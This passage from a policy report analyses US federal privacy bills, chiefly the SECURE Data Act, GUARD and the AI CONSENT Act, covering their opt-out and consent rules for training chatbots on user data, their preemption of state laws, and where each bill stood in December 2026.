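The second bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), would cover chatbot developers. It would generally apply to companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and have annual revenue of at least $25 million. A lower threshold would apply to companies that make much of their money from selling data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Contextualizing the Proposed SECURE Data Act in the State Privacy Landscape* finds that the bill closely resembles many existing state laws.

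The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling used to make important decisions about them. It has no opt-out for AI training. Like GLBA, it would let people stop a developer from selling their chats but not from training its own model on them.

Unlike GUARD, the bill restricts secondary use. A company would need consent to use data for a purpose that was neither reasonably necessary for nor compatible with the purposes it had disclosed. If a developer had promised not to train on Anna's chats and later decided to, it would probably need her consent. It would not need her consent if it had listed training in its privacy notice from the beginning, so companies would again have a reason to promise less.

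Another provision could remove even this protection. Under it, nothing in the bill would restrict a company's ability to collect, use or keep personal data to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair a product, service, or technology". Developers would have good reason to argue that training is research to improve a product. A critic could reply that building a model for millions of customers is ordinary production, not internal research. If developers won, they could also avoid the bill's separate requirement to get consent before processing sensitive data.

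The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce the law, but they would first have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation. If the company did so and promised in writing not to repeat it, the law would treat the violation as never having happened. This makes sense for a missing paragraph in a privacy notice, but it is less clear how a developer would fix a model already trained on data it should not have used. The developer might argue that it only had to stop using the data and could keep the model. Individuals could not sue under the bill, and GUARD adds no right to sue either.

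At a House hearing in June 2026, even Republicans questioned the bill's use of opt-outs. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Representative Kat Cammack of Florida wanted "a blatant opt-in" for data sharing. Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon doubted that online consent meant much, since he often scrolled past policies and clicked "yes" himself. His experience supports Willis's warning that an opt-in can fail too. But it is a weak argument for an opt-out, because someone who clicks "yes" without reading is unlikely to look for a way to opt out.

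The bill would also order a study of browser or device settings that could automatically send people's objections to every company. The study would not be due for three years and would not require companies to honour such settings.

### The argument over state laws

GUARD would replace the provision that Senator Sarbanes added to GLBA in 1999. State privacy and security laws would no longer apply to financial institutions or to the information GLBA protects. State insurance regulators could still adopt their own rules, but those rules could not be stricter than the federal agencies' rules.

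The change would be large in the few states that now require consent. Banks in North Dakota must get a customer's permission before sharing data for joint marketing, but under GUARD they could share it without permission, and the customer could not opt out. North Dakotans would also lose their right to at least $1,000 when a bank intentionally breaks the state's rules. Customers in Vermont, whom many national banks now treat as having opted out, would have to opt out themselves.

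Together, the two bills would leave some people with fewer rights than they have now. In the earlier example, GLBA probably does not protect someone who browses an online lender's website but never applies for a loan, but California's privacy law can. GUARD would override the state law because the lender is a financial institution, and SECURE would exempt the lender for the same reason. GUARD would also add data aggregators to GLBA's definition of a financial institution, so SECURE would exempt them too.

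SECURE's own broad preemption clause would bar states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act". Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, told the hearing that under the bill Maryland could no longer ban sales of sensitive data, and Californians would lose their one-step way to delete their data from all data brokers. He said the bill would also invalidate state laws on other subjects, including wiretapping and robocalls. It would probably preempt Connecticut's new duty to disclose the training of language models too, since SECURE has its own rules on privacy notices.

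Supporters want to end what they call a patchwork of state laws. Roll Call reports that 22 states have general privacy laws, and Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida argued that people's protection should not depend on where they live. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said that small companies struggled with the differences between states, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026).

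People in the other 28 states would gain rights under SECURE. The case for replacing stricter state financial laws is weaker, because only a few states require consent for financial data sharing. A national standard could also be strict.

Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC, a privacy group that has long criticised GLBA, objected to the federal standard itself. She told the hearing that SECURE would let companies go on using data as they pleased if they disclosed the use in "a privacy policy that we know few consumers read". The responses to the 2001 bank notices support her claim that few consumers read such policies. She also criticised the bill's lack of a right to sue.

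Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes SECURE because a federal ceiling would limit the state legislature's ability to respond to new technologies, as Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports. For AI, this is the strongest objection. Most of GLBA's opt-out rules have not changed since 1999, long before banks were training large models on customers' payments. If Congress took as long to update a new law, states would have to wait for it to act.

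Preemption has also come up in bills on AI itself. A bipartisan House proposal from June for an AI framework would preempt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026). Whether it would block a state law requiring consent for AI training would depend on which laws it covered.

### Bills that would require consent for training

The most direct federal proposal is the AI CONSENT Act, which Democratic senators Peter Welch of Vermont and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico introduced in March 2024. The bill would have required companies to get a person's "express informed consent" before training an AI system on their personally identifiable information, according to the *AI CONSENT Act One Pager* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2024). The Federal Trade Commission would have written the detailed rules.

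The bill would have required companies to explain how they would use the data and make clear that people could refuse, according to Axios' *Senators unveil AI data consent bill* (2024). The Commission would also have had to consider "consumer fatigue" from too many such requests. That was sensible, given how Bentz deals with them. People may stop reading these requests if every app asks for consent.

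The bill would have treated training without consent as an unfair or deceptive practice, which the Commission could punish. It covered only identifiable information, so a company might have avoided the consent requirement by removing people's names before training. The sponsors seem to have anticipated this problem. *Welch, Luján Introduce Bill to Require Online Platforms Receive Consumers' Consent* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2024) says the Commission would also study how well de-identification works now that AI tools have advanced.

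In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that use their personal data or copyrighted work for AI without their express prior consent. People could join class actions even if they had signed an agreement not to, according to the National Law Review.

The right to bring class actions could matter more than the consent rule itself. Few people would hire a lawyer over their own chats, but a case on behalf of millions of users could be expensive enough to make a developer change its default. The cost could also be out of proportion to the harm, particularly if the developer made an honest mistake about what counted as consent. Regulators can consider the harm and the developer's intent when they decide whether to bring a case, but private lawyers have less reason to.

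Welch also reintroduced the TRAIN Act that July. It would create a subpoena process to make developers disclose training data. This could help people find out whether a developer had used their material, but it would not require the developer to ask them first.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The House bills had made little visible progress. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) showed that bill still in the Energy and Commerce Committee in late August, and there is no sign that it or GUARD had reached a committee vote by early December. The AI CONSENT Act never left the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. There is no sign that its sponsors have reintroduced it.

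The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress has not passed GUARD, SECURE and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill by then, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to introduce new bills. H.R. 1165, the earlier attempt to rewrite GLBA's privacy rules, won committee approval in the previous Congress but did not become law.
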